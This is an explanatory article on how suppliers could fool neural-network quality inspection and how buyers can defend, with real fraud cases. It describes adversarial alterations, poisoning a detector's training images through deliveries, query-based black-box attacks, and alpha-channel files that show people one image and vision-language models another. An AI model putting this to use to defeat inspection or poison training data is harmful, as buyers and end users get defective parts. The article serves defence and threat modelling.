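# How suppliers could fool automated quality inspection, and how buyers can defend against it

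## How automated inspection works and what a supplier gains by fooling it

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to decide whether a manufactured part is good enough to use or sell. Such systems have spread through industry since the 1970s (Martin, Heinzel and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning Strategies for Industrial Surface Defect Detection Systems*). Early systems looked for features that engineers had chosen, such as edges or surface texture. Newer ones use an *inspection model*, a neural network trained on example images to pass or reject a part based on its picture.

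When a part comes from an outside supplier, the inspection decision also determines whether the supplier gets paid. A defective part that passes earns the supplier as much as a good one. Suppliers had reasons to deceive human inspectors and falsify paper certificates long before cameras were used, and the same reasons apply when a model inspects the parts.

### From the lamp to the decision

Two research groups have worked with Philips on inspecting its printed products, so the printed casing of an electric shaver is a convenient example. *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes the equipment at the company's factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands. After applying the logo, the printer triggers a camera. Lamps and a reflection box keep the light constant between pictures, because a change in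 light would shift all the pixel values the model works from. The picture goes to a server in the plant, a neural network classifies it, and the product either continues to assembly or is thrown away.

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what can happen between picture and decision. In its design for the shaver's chassis, one program cuts the chassis out of the background and another checks the print. The next step is an *anomaly detector*, an inspection model trained only on images of good parts. It contains a "teacher" network and a smaller "student" network trained to copy the teacher's output on good chassis. The two outputs are close wherever the surface is clean. They differ at a smudge, because the student's training included no smudges, and the size of the difference at each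 point gives a heatmap of suspicious areas. Another network, which captures the overall structure of the part, contributes to the same heatmap.

To reach a decision, the system reduces the heatmap to one number, the *anomaly score*. Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, typically add up the pixel values, and note that taking the maximum instead makes the score less sensitive to the size of the flaw. A chassis that scores below a set *threshold* passes, and one that scores above it goes to another network, which classifies the defect (fingerprint, smudge, interrupted print) and estimates its own uncertainty so that a person can check the doubtful cases. On the timings that Sapoutzoglou and colleagues report, inspecting a good chassis takes about half a second. They describe work in progress and have not yet evaluated the whole chain in operation.

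In this design, people review only the parts that score above the threshold, so a supplier who can get a chassis to score below it avoids human review.

### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

The Drachten line uses the other main kind of inspection model, a *classifier* trained on labelled examples of both good and defective parts. Its image set held 2,700 good prints, 244 double prints and 620 interrupted ones. Where such labels exist, classifiers usually catch more defects than detectors trained without them, according to *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023). They can also identify the type of defect, which helps the factory find the cause.

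Labelled examples of defects are hard to get, though, because a well-run factory makes few defects. Martin and colleagues photographed 324 defective moulded parts, each in 135 overlapping segments, and only about 1.5% of the resulting 43,740 images contained a defect. A new part or a new camera may well have no examples at all. Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) say in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection under Data Scarcity* that defective samples often don't exist for a given set-up. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues had 10 to 15 real training images of each defect and created the rest with an image generator. Trained on 500 images per class, their better classifier identified the defect correctly in 20 of 24 real test cases.

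A worse problem than scarcity is that a classifier has no category for a defect missing from its training data, and may confidently label it as a different defect. An anomaly detector avoids this, at least in principle, because anything sufficiently unlike a good part should get a high anomaly score. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues trained theirs on 50 defect-free images. Detectors trained on good parts are therefore the natural choice for a buyer starting out with a new supplier.

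### Escapes, false rejects and the threshold

An inspection model can make two mistakes. An *escape* is a defective part that it accepts, and the *escape rate* is the share of defective parts accepted. A *false reject* is a good part that it rejects. Suppose that five good chassis score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and four defective ones score 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. (The numbers are invented.) The scores overlap, so no threshold gets everything right:

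| Threshold | Escapes (of 4 defective) | False rejects (of 5 good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 2 |

Researchers often summarise a model by its *AUROC*, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random defective image scores higher than a random good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one defective and one good chassis. The defective one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 85% in every row of the table.

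Real trade-offs can be much harsher than the invented one. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026) screened 249 images of knitted fabric, 20 of them defective. A simple edge detector found 16 of the 20 defective images at a sensitive setting and 7 at a laxer one. Their accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 219 of the 229 good images at the sensitive setting and 99 at the laxer one. A trained anomaly detector flagged all 20 defective images, but also 113 good ones. That many false alarms is tolerable only because flagged fabric goes on to a further check. The result is also optimistic, because Hossen and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 249 images. Even at face value, finding 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true escape rate as high as 17%.

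They also computed a threshold from good fabric alone, using the score that 99% of good images stay under. It was nearly eight times higher and would have produced about two false alarms on the 229 good images. They don't report how many defects would have escaped at that threshold. Similarly, a buyer who has only good parts can set the false reject rate in advance but can't estimate the escape rate from them. Pröll and colleagues try to fill this gap by painting artificial defects of graded severity onto images of sound parts. On turbine runners, their detector reached an AUROC of 98.0% against such defects, though it still had trouble detecting the mild ones.

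Commercial pressure pushes the threshold up. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a data set of almost 1.2 million examples from a Bosch production line, of which 0.6% were anomalous. At that rate, 10,000 parts contain 60 defects, and a false reject rate of 1% also throws out 99 good parts. Any supplier can rightly complain about those 99, but a dishonest one will do so because a higher threshold also lets more defects through.

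Published scores give buyers limited reassurance. The standard test for anomaly detectors, which Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021) released in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*, has 5,354 images in 15 categories, including everyday objects such as screws, zippers and pills. Bauer and Müller report an image-level AUROC of 99.9% on it, but *Flow Mismatching* (2026) cautions that benchmark accuracy alone doesn't establish that a model suits a production process. AUROC is also an average over random defects, and a supplier can choose which defects to submit. In the invented example with the threshold at 0.35, one defective chassis in four escapes detection. A supplier who works out which kind of flaw scores 0.25, and ships only defective chassis of that kind, gets them all accepted.

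### Adversarial examples, evasion and poisoning

Instead of choosing among existing defects, a supplier could alter a defective part so that it scores lower. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong answer. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and a slight change to each one moves the score by only 0.00005. If the changes are random, as with sensor noise, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.005. If someone chooses every change so that it lowers the score, the total is 0.5, a hundred times as much. That would lower the chassis's score from 0.60 to 0.10, below every threshold in the table. Real networks don't simply add up the effects of each pixel, but for small changes they often come close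 enough for this to work.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by when they happen. *Evasion* happens after training, when the attacker alters the finished model's input. *Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data. Anastasiou and colleagues consider both for the Drachten line, and several of their digital attacks cut the classifier's accuracy sharply. They assume the attacker is an intruder who breaks into the camera or the servers over the network.

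A supplier can fool an inspection system without breaking into it, because the supplier makes the parts that the camera photographs. It has a legitimate reason to touch every part, but it can alter only the part, not the digital image, so any change to the surface must still work under the inspection lighting and through the lens. A supplier can also poison the detector's training data through ordinary deliveries. If a buyer trains a detector on the first 50 chassis delivered, and the supplier has deliberately put a faint flaw on some of them, the detector may come to treat that flaw as normal. With only 50 pictures, each one is 2% of the detector's examples of a good part.

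### What a passed defect is worth

Suppose the buyer pays €2.00 for each accepted chassis (the figures are again invented) and the supplier finds one with a bad print. The supplier can scrap the chassis and recover €0.10 of plastic, or strip and reprint it for €0.60 and then sell it. The money already spent on making it is gone either way. If the defective chassis passes inspection as it is, the supplier makes €1.90 more than by scrapping it and €0.60 more than by reworking it. The gain from cheating is how much more the supplier makes than under the best honest option, so for a print that can be redone it's €0.60.

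The gain per chassis is small, but it adds up with volume. A supplier that ships 50,000 chassis a month with 3% of them defective has 1,500 bad prints. Getting them through inspection gains it €900 a month if rework is possible and €2,850 if it isn't. The cost of finding out what passes comes mostly at the start, while the gain recurs every month.

Returned lots change the picture. A *lot* is a batch of parts that the buyer accepts or rejects together. Say a lot of 1,000 chassis contains 30 bad ones, and that a returned lot costs the supplier €350 in freight and sorting. Reworking the 30 beforehand costs €18. A supplier who expects the inspection to work will obviously spend the €18. One who can get the lot through regardless saves the €18 and has no return to fear. (The chance of being caught later, and the penalty for it, belong in the sum too, but they depend on audits and the contract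 rather than on the camera.)

A supplier may gain more by cutting costs on the parts it now makes well than by skipping rework on the defective ones. If the inspection model can no longer distinguish a poor print from a sound one, the supplier has little reason to keep the process under control. An ink that costs €0.05 less per chassis saves €2,500 a month over 50,000 parts, compared with €900 from skipping rework. A buyer who estimates the supplier's incentive from today's defect rate will therefore probably underestimate it.

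### Where the inspection takes place

A supplier's ability to act on this depends a lot on who controls the camera. When parts are inspected at the buyer's dock, the buyer controls the lamps, the model and the threshold. The supplier controls the parts and how they are grouped into lots, and learns about the model mainly from which parts the buyer returns. But the buyer discovers a bad lot only after somebody has paid to ship it.

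Inspection at the supplier's plant catches defective parts before they are shipped. At the company in Martin and colleagues' study, which makes moulded parts, staff examine every part through a magnifying lens before delivery. If a camera replaced the lens, inspecting at the plant would save freight and time, but the supplier, which profits when parts pass, would control the equipment. Its staff could dim a lamp, present a rejected part again at a different angle, or show the camera one part and pack another. They could also run as many parts as they like through the model and see which ones pass.

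When an independent firm does the inspection, the supplier no longer controls the equipment, but it could still tamper with the batch between inspection and loading. If the supplier selects and pays the firm, the firm also has some reason to keep the supplier happy.

### How cheating differs from drift

Ordinary production also goes wrong gradually as print heads wear, ink thins and lamps age, which engineers call *process drift*. This drift can hurt an inspection model. The machine-vision company MVTec built its newer test set, MVTec AD 2, with lighting that may not appear in the training images. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) re-ran a published anomaly detector on that set. One changed lighting condition lowered the AUROC of two versions of the detector by 1.7 and 5.1 points, while both scored about a point higher with overexposure. Each comparison included only 4 to 12 good images, so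 the individual figures are noisy.

What drift doesn't do is respond to the score. To see why this matters, write the escape rate as a weighted average over kinds of defect,

escape rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃,

where each w is the share of one kind among all defects and each e is the escape rate for that kind. Let smudges make up 50% of defects and escape 5% of the time, interrupted prints 40% and 10%, and misplaced prints 10% and 40%. The overall escape rate is 10.5%. If a loose printing jig doubles the share of misplaced prints at the expense of smudges, it rises to 14%. The buyer's old estimate is now somewhat off, and a fresh sample of defects would correct it.

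A supplier trying to fool the inspection chooses which defects to ship by looking at the escape rate for each type. If it reworks the parts with smudged or interrupted prints and ships the ones with misplaced prints, the overall escape rate goes to 40% without any change to the model. If it can also alter the parts, it can raise the escape rate for each type. Because the defects now depend on the test, a rate that the buyer measured on last year's defects is a poor guide to this year's.

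Statistical guarantees have the same problem. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calibrates the rate of false alarms on good parts, but the result depends on images being sampled independently, and the analysis leaves out drift and dependence between successive parts. A cheating supplier creates such dependence, because a trick that works on one chassis will tend to work on the next. At an escape rate of 10.5%, about three of 30 chassis with ordinary defects get through and the other 27 are rejected, which someone will notice, whereas all 30 would get through with an alteration that works reliably, and none would appear in the supplier's rejection record.

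## How suppliers have cheated inspection so far

Suppliers have usually had easier ways to get a defect past a buyer than altering a part so that a model misreads it. In most of the cases below, the supplier falsified the paperwork or the test, but in two the cheaters altered the product itself.

### Forged and altered records

PMI Industries, a machining company in Rochester, New York, made flight-critical parts for SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy rockets. Before parts left the supplier, SQA Services inspected them for SpaceX and signed a report. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Penn Yan Man Charged With Falsifying Inspection Reports For Space Parts*, a quality assurance engineer at PMI falsified at least 38 of these reports. SpaceX and SQA believed that someone had photocopied the SQA inspector's signature and pasted it in with a computer. Investigators identified at least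 76 parts that PMI had shipped even though SQA had rejected them or never inspected them.

The engineer joined PMI in March 2017, and an audit that SpaceX had ordered exposed the forgeries in January 2018, so they went undetected for less than eleven months. PMI's parts affected ten government missions. The engineer pleaded guilty in 2020 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Pen Yan Man Pleads Guilty To Falsifying Inspection Reports For Space Parts*) and faced up to 15 years in prison. The local news report *Penn Yan man sentenced to probation for forging SpaceX parts in Rochester* (2020) says he got probation. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2020) lists three years of supervised release and $126,813 in restitution for an engineer it doesn't name, but whose offence matches. The forgeries let PMI ship parts that it would otherwise have had to fix, scrap or hold back, but it then lost SpaceX's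 business, worth about $200,000 a month, and closed.

The inspection worked for the parts that SQA rejected, but SpaceX learned the results from a document that PMI could edit. A camera at the supplier's plant has the same weakness if the supplier's staff send the buyer the list of parts that passed.

Sapa Profiles, an Oregon company that made aluminium extrusions, falsified test results for 19 years. Its hundreds of customers included contractors who used its metal in rockets and missiles. To show that the metal was strong enough, Sapa ran tensile tests, in which a machine measures the force needed to slowly stretch a sample until it tears. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes two overlapping schemes. From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager had failing results changed by hand to passing ones, which went onto the customers'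 certificates. From about 2002 to September 2015, the supervisor of the testing lab did the same in the company's computer system. Computerising the records didn't prevent the fraud, because people with a motive to change the results could still do so.

Sapa gained by scrapping less metal and avoiding delays. Its employees gained too, because their bonuses depended partly on a production measure. The people running the test therefore had a personal stake in the result, which a buyer can easily miss when considering only the company's incentives.

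In 2019 the company agreed to pay $46 million, and it was put on three years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Hydro Extrusion Portland, INC., f/k/a Sapa Profiles, Inc*. The lab supervisor went to prison for three years. NASA blames the metal for two failed launches, which it says cost $700 million, according to Fortune (2019). Sapa disputes this, and the settlement didn't resolve the question. NASA's inspector general said his office played a central role in unravelling the scheme, though the Justice Department doesn't explain what first raised suspicion. The scheme may have lasted so long partly because customers relied on the certificates. A NASA director said in a statement carried by Fortune that the agency does some testing of its own but can't retest every component.

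The director of AOG Technics, a British trader in aircraft parts, needed even less equipment. He ran the company from a home office in Surrey. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* says he doctored genuine airworthiness certificates on his home computer and invented quality managers to sign documents. Between January 2019 and July 2023 the company sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, for £6.9 million. The scheme collapsed when an airline asked the manufacturer Safran whether one part was authentic. Airlines grounded planes, and airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million, nearly six times what the parts had sold for. The director pleaded guilty, and in 2026 he received a prison sentence of four years and eight months.

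The fraud ran for four and a half years, and a little routine checking would probably have ended it much sooner. AOG sold about 1,100 of these parts a month. Suppose each had its own certificate and any query to the supposed manufacturer would have exposed the forgery. If customers had checked one certificate in 1,000 at random, they would have caught the fraud after about 1,000 parts on average, less than a month's sales.

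Skipping the test is even cheaper. Judd Wire, a Massachusetts company, makes wire and cable for the US Navy. In a settlement agreement with the company, the US Department of Justice contends that Judd Wire didn't perform all the tests its specifications required on products made between September 2011 and August 2021. Lotshaw (2026) reported that a Massachusetts wire manufacturer, evidently Judd Wire, would pay about $1 million to settle such allegations.

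Testing laboratories can also report dishonestly. Kite (2026) reported in *Texas lab CEO sentenced for falsifying dozens of wastewater test results* that a laboratory's chief executive received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine for three years of false results.

### Interfering with the test

Suppliers can also manipulate tests that they carry out themselves. Insect Shield, a company in North Carolina, treated US Army uniforms with the insect repellent permethrin. According to Military Times' *Insect Shield to pay $1.4M to settle Army uniform testing lawsuit* (2026), the government alleged that the company was under pressure to speed up the tests because it couldn't get paid until they were complete. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Insect Shield LLC and Co-Founder's Estate Agree to Pay $1.4M* describes allegations that, between 2015 and 2021, the company combined results from different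 rounds of testing, relabelled samples to hide where they came from, retested more often than the contract allowed and concealed failures.

A former employee sued Insect Shield in 2019 under a whistleblower law, and the alleged conduct continued for about two years after she sued. The company settled for $1.4 million, of which she received $315,000. Insect Shield disputes the allegations, and the settlement includes no finding of liability.

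Retesting and combining results can defeat a test almost completely, even though they sound like minor irregularities. In an invented example, a lot passes if three samples all pass, and each sample from a poor lot has a 70% chance of passing. The poor lot then has a 34% chance of passing an honest test (0.7³ = 0.343). If the supplier can quietly run a second round after a failure, the same lot's chance rises to 57%. If the supplier can pick any three passing samples from the six in both rounds, the chance rises to 93%.

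A supplier can show a rejected part to the camera again at a new angle, which works best on parts that score close to the threshold. A buyer who sees only the final result for each part can't tell that this happened, so the system needs to log every attempt, including the rejected ones, against the part's serial number.

Suppliers can also cheat by testing something other than what the buyer is getting. The U.S. Department of Justice accused Tetra Tech EC, which oversaw the cleanup of radioactive material at a former naval shipyard in San Francisco, of misrepresenting where its soil samples came from. The trade site GRC Report's *DOJ Secures $61.2 Million in False Claims Act Settlements Across Health Care* says the allegations included replacing potentially contaminated soil with clean soil, and that the company paid $57 million to resolve them. Local News Matters (2026) reported the settlement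 in August. Tetra Tech sold a service, but a parts supplier could swap samples just as well.

Sapa's lab supervisor tampered with the tests as well as the records. He told employees to cut samples outside the specification and to run the tensile machines faster than the standard allowed, which can make metal appear stronger. The readings from such a test are invalid but unedited, so an auditor looking for altered numbers would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a supplier could dim the lamp above an inspection camera without editing the image file.

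The best-known example of altering the product itself is the melamine scandal in China, which became public in 2008. Dairies estimated the protein in raw milk from its nitrogen content, because protein contains nitrogen while milk fat and milk sugar contain almost none. Some dealers watered down their milk to have more to sell, then raised the protein reading by adding melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. The usual conversion for milk multiplies nitrogen by 6.38 to get protein, so each gram of melamine counted as more than four grams of protein. The fraud came out after babies fed on formula developed kidney stones. About 300,000 fell ill and at least six died, and China executed two of the people responsible.

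Catching this required a test for melamine. A more precise nitrogen test wouldn't have helped, because the nitrogen really was in the milk. Of all these cases, this one most resembles an adversarial example, because someone changed the input to exploit the gap between what the buyer wanted and what the test measured. But the dealers were exploiting a simple, published rule, while an inspection model's rule consists of a great many learned numbers, and a supplier may know none of them.

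### Surfaces altered to look right

Dealers in counterfeit electronics remove used chips from scrapped circuit boards, sand off the old markings, apply a fresh coating and print a new part number or a more recent date. The buyer pays for a new chip and gets one that is worn or was never rated for the job. The dealer earns the difference in price between scrap and a new chip, which can be especially large when the manufacturer has stopped making that model.

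Automated visual inspection could help catch refinished chips. Sanding leaves scratches, and a new coating often has a slightly different texture from the original. An anomaly detector trained on genuine chips might well detect either, particularly under magnification. But dealers can improve their refinishing, and even a perfect image of the surface gives little information about wear inside the chip. A buyer needs an electrical test or an X-ray to check for that. Refinishing also hides the evidence from both people and models, whereas an adversarial example can leave a defect in plain view of a person.

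A seller may be able to pass off the wrong part without altering its surface if it already looks right. Briseño (2026), in *4 Military Parts Contractors Charged With Wire Fraud*, reported the indictment of four contractors in Tennessee over fuel injector, turbocharger and generator parts. Prosecutors allege that the contractors let the US military believe that unapproved aftermarket parts came from the original manufacturer. If the allegations are true, a camera would have been of limited use, because an aftermarket part can have no visible defects and still not be the part the buyer ordered.

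### What a better inspection model would have stopped

The methods differ in what they cost the supplier and in how much a better inspection model would help the buyer:

| Method | What the supplier needs | Would a better inspection model stop it? | More direct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a test | Nothing; it saves money | No | The buyer runs or witnesses the test |
| Editing results or forging signatures | A pen or a computer | No | Results go straight to the buyer |
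| Forging a certificate | A computer | No | The buyer asks the supposed issuer |
| Repeating tests until one passes | Extra testing time | Partly, if its scores vary less between attempts | A log of every attempt |
| Swapping the sample | A good sample | Only if it can recognise the individual part | The buyer chooses and marks the sample |
| Adding something that fools the measurement | Material for every batch | No, if it measures the same thing | A second test that works differently |
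| Refinishing the surface | Work on every part | Often, though not for hidden wear | Electrical tests or X-rays |

A better inspection model does least to stop the cheapest methods of cheating. Forging a certificate takes about as much effort for 1,000 parts as for one, whereas physically altering parts usually costs something for each one. In the earlier shaver example, the supplier gained €0.60 by passing a bad chassis instead of reprinting it, so an alteration would have to cost less than €0.60 per chassis to be worth making. Changing "reject" to "pass" in a file costs practically nothing. A supplier who can do that has no reason to use adversarial examples, so hardening the model will do little for the buyer while the file can still be changed.

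Once the buyer secures the records, however, altering the product becomes more attractive. The melamine case suggests this, since the dealers didn't run the dairies' nitrogen tests and so changed the milk. One case can't show how often suppliers switch methods this way. But a buyer who inspects parts at its own dock and denies the supplier access to the results should expect any remaining cheating to involve the parts themselves or the supplier's selection of which parts to send.

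Forged paperwork is probably overrepresented among the documented cases, because it is relatively easy to expose and prove. SQA could recognise that its inspector hadn't signed PMI's reports, and Safran could tell that AOG's certificate was a fake. Nobody can similarly confirm whether a mark on a chassis is genuine. If a buyer finds a defective part that the model passed, the obvious explanation is that the model made an ordinary mistake, and the supplier can blame the mark on a badly adjusted printer.

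None of these cases involved an attack on an inspection model, so a buyer can't infer from them whether suppliers have already used adversarial examples. For such an attack to become public, someone would have to find the defective part, realise that the alteration was deliberate and be willing to say so. That would most likely happen because an employee talked, as one did at Insect Shield, or because a second inspection that didn't rely on the same model caught the defect.

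## Deciding what the supplier knows and can reach

None of these past frauds involved an attack on an inspection model, so a buyer has to work out which attacks are possible in its own set-up. Security engineers do this with a *threat model*, a written description of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. A threat model for a supplier fits on one page and covers six points: the supplier's goal, its knowledge of the inspection model, the feedback it gets, what it can touch, its cost per part and its risk if caught.

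### The six points

The supplier wants defective parts to pass. It gains nothing when a good part fails or when the model mistakes one defect for another. Published attack results often count every wrong answer, so they can make a model look more vulnerable to a supplier than it is. If the classifier at Drachten mistakes a double print for an interrupted one, that counts as an error, but the shaver is still rejected. The attacker in *GuidedRay* (2026) is closer to a supplier because it has to push an image into one particular class, which for a supplier would be "good".

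The attacker's knowledge of the model varies more. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its learned numbers. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the model's decisions or has no details about it. Suppliers usually fall in between. Rahman and Shafae (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing*, argue that suppliers are in effect insiders because they have access to product designs and other data. They also cite a finding that 44% of manufacturers leave sensitive files open to all employees, so an inspection procedure can easily leak.

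Keeping an anomaly detector secret protects it less than a buyer might expect. Training one takes only pictures of good parts (50 in the shaver design), and the supplier has plenty of good parts. A supplier that guesses the type of detector and sets up a similar camera could train a rough copy on pictures of its own parts. The copy's lighting and threshold would differ from the buyer's, but an alteration that fools one model sometimes fools another.

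A buyer should therefore assume that the supplier knows the kind of model and roughly how the camera is set up. The buyer can still keep secret the settings that are easy to change, such as the threshold or which of several lighting angles it will use on a given day. Rahman and Shafae recommend randomness in inspection for this reason. Their example is a measuring machine that checks only the holes and dimensions in its program, so it misses any change to the rest of the part.

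Feedback is whatever the supplier learns about the model's decisions, from a returned lot to a picture with the suspicious area marked. The supplier can always reach the parts, and may also be able to reach the lamps, the camera, the image files, the training pictures and the gate that removes rejected parts from the line.

To estimate the cost, separate the one-off expense of finding out what passes, F, from the expense of altering each part, c. If each passed defect gains the supplier g and it has N of them, its profit before any penalty is

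N(g − c) − F.

In the shaver example, N is 1,500 a month and g is €0.60. An alteration that costs €0.20 per chassis would earn the supplier €600 a month. If the supplier spent €5,000 finding the alteration, it would break even after a little over eight months. A buyer who changes the lighting or retrains the model every six months might therefore make the attack unprofitable, if the change stops the alteration from working.

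A supplier's risk in cheating depends on whether anyone notices and can prove intent. People are slow to suspect sabotage. Rahman and Shafae describe two experiments in which researchers tampered with the digital files used to make a part. The participants got parts with the wrong dimensions and were convinced an ordinary production error was to blame. The threat model therefore shouldn't assume that one discovered defect will expose the supplier.

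The answers depend heavily on where the inspection takes place:

| | Buyer's dock | Supplier's plant | Independent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Defective parts pass | Defective parts pass | Defective parts pass |
| Knowledge of the model | What the buyer discloses, plus a rough copy | Possibly everything, if the model file is on a computer there | What the firm or its staff disclose, plus a rough copy |
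| Feedback | Returns and notices, days or weeks later | Every decision at once, and scores if the screen shows them | The firm's report on each lot |
| What it can touch | Parts and how it groups them into lots | Also lamps, camera, files and gate | Parts before inspection, and perhaps before loading |
| Cost of trying one altered part | The part and its freight | A few seconds, and it can reuse the part | The part and a share of the firm's fee |
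| Evidence if caught | Altered parts in the buyer's hands | Altered parts, and logs that the supplier may be able to edit | Altered parts and the firm's own records |

A buyer who inspects at the supplier's plant should plan for a white-box attacker unless they have good reason to think the supplier can't get the model file.

### What rejections teach the supplier

Suppose a chassis scores 0.60 and the threshold for rejection is 0.35. If the supplier receives scores, it can change the chassis slightly, resubmit it and learn from a new score of 0.57 that the change helped. If it receives only the decision, it gets "reject" both times and can't tell whether the change helped. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the reason attacks that rely on decisions alone are hard. The decision usually changes only when an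 input is close to the boundary between two classes, so the attacker has to search in that narrow region.

Attackers make up for this by submitting many *queries*, which are inputs used to see what the model decides. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) reports that ordinary black-box attacks can take hundreds or even thousands of rounds. Some take far more because the attacker is trying to avoid one kind of query that has worse consequences, such as an image that an online filter would flag. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes an earlier attack that made about 10 million queries for every 1,000 of the kind it tried to avoid.

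That bargain doesn't work with real parts, because every query uses one. At 50,000 chassis a month, 10 million queries would take nearly 17 years. A supplier with a copy of the model that takes half a second per image could run 1,000 queries in about eight minutes. With real chassis, the same 1,000 queries would take 19 years if each attempt depends on the result of the last and results arrive weekly.

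The supplier can save time by sending many variants at once, but then it uses more parts. It pays freight on each rejected chassis, and if the alteration has ruined the chassis for reprinting, it also loses the €1.30 it would have saved by reprinting rather than scrapping it. Results from real parts are also noisy, since no two smudges are quite alike. If one kind of alteration passes 10% of the time and another 20%, the supplier needs to send about 200 of each to have a good chance of telling them apart. Software attacks can also adjust single pixels by exact amounts, which nobody can do on a physical surface.

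These obstacles slow an attacker down but don't necessarily stop one. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) includes a recent decision-only attack in its tests because the attack often succeeds with very few queries. *GuidedRay* also gives its attacker some examples from the class it wants to reach. For a supplier, these examples are good parts, and it has plenty of them.

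A supplier can also learn from ordinary deliveries. If it ships its 1,500 bad prints a month with the rest, and knows which ones they are, it can find out which flaws pass inspection without altering any prints. This doesn't look suspicious, since every supplier ships some defects. It may be all the feedback a supplier needs to choose among its existing defects.

Images make the feedback much more useful to the supplier. A rejection notice with the inspection picture attached reveals the lighting, angle and resolution, and a heatmap also reveals which areas raised the score. After a few months the supplier has many pictures from the buyer's camera, each with the model's decision. It can use them to train a better copy of the model, then experiment on that copy in software for almost nothing. It needs real parts only to confirm that an alteration works.

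### How much to tell the supplier

A buyer can't simply send nothing, because an honest supplier needs to know what went wrong. The main options are these:

| What the buyer sends | What a dishonest supplier learns | What an honest supplier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Score, image and heatmap for every part | How each change moves the score | Nothing |
| Image of each rejected part, without a score | The lighting and angle, and which flaws fail | How close the part came to passing |
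| Accept or reject for each part | Which flaws pass, after many parts | The position of the defect, unless it gets the part back |
| Number of rejects in each lot | Roughly how a batch of altered parts did | The chance to rework the rejects or trace them to one machine |

The buyer can also delay its feedback, which limits how many times a year the supplier can adjust its method, however much the feedback reveals. A supplier that gets feedback once a week has 52 chances a year to adjust, against thousands if it gets feedback immediately. But the delay also hurts an honest supplier. At 50,000 chassis a month, about 11,500 pass under a loose printing jig before a weekly report arrives. The buyer could reduce that loss by warning the supplier immediately when rejects rise sharply and holding back the details until the end of the week.

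A reasonable compromise is to put a person between the model and the supplier. An inspector examines the rejected parts, writes down each defect and its position ("smudge, lower left, 3 mm") and photographs it with an ordinary camera. The supplier can use this to find the cause without receiving the score, the heatmap or the image the model used. If the supplier disputes a reject, the same inspector checks it by hand, and the buyer pays for the part if the supplier is right, without having to explain how the model reached its decision.

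This takes staff time and isn't always worth it. A buyer whose threat model already assumes the supplier has a good copy of the inspection model gains little by withholding pictures. The same is true if the supplier runs the camera, because the pictures are already on its premises.

### Access to image files

Some attacks need access to the picture files and leave the part alone. One of them uses transparency. A colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Some file formats, such as PNG, can store a fourth, called the *alpha channel*, which sets how transparent the pixel is. When a person opens the file, the viewing program blends transparent pixels with the background, which is usually white. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, take a pixel with a brightness of 0.1 that is 20% opaque. It appears on screen as

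0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82,

a light grey. A program that ignores the alpha channel gets the original 0.1, which is nearly black. One file can thus show a person one picture and give a model another.

Xia and Chen found that 98 of the 100 image-recognition systems they examined discard the alpha channel, which stores transparency. They produced 6,500 deceptive files, and every system that could read the file format gave the answer the researchers wanted. Twenty volunteers who looked at a set of the pictures noticed nothing odd. The method works only in grey regions of an image, because transparency can't change the balance between the colours. This limit does little to protect buyers of bare metal parts, which are mostly grey.

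In *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* (PLOS ONE, 2026), Jiang, Yuan and colleagues applied the idea to industrial pictures. They made files that look to a person like a screw thread but contain something else in the colour channels, and gave them to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-VL2 and Kimi, three AI models that can describe images. ChatGPT-4o described one as "a light-colored puppy close-up photo". Its score on a standard measure of how well a description matches its image fell from 32.5 to between 18.0 and 23.7, and the other two models also did worse. Some of the figures need caution, because for one attack on Kimi the wording scores are identical to those for the untouched image, even though Kimi's description had changed from a threaded metal surface to a forest.

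The models hadn't really misread anything. They described the picture in the colour channels, and the people were the ones who saw something else.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of putting such files in training data. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used program for finding objects in images, on eight deceptive files for every two normal ones, and its detection score dropped by 14.6%. FastGAN, an image generator that factories could use to create artificial defects, began producing something closer to a cat. Both results come from poisoning the training data, so they don't show that an alpha channel can fool an already trained detector in the same way.

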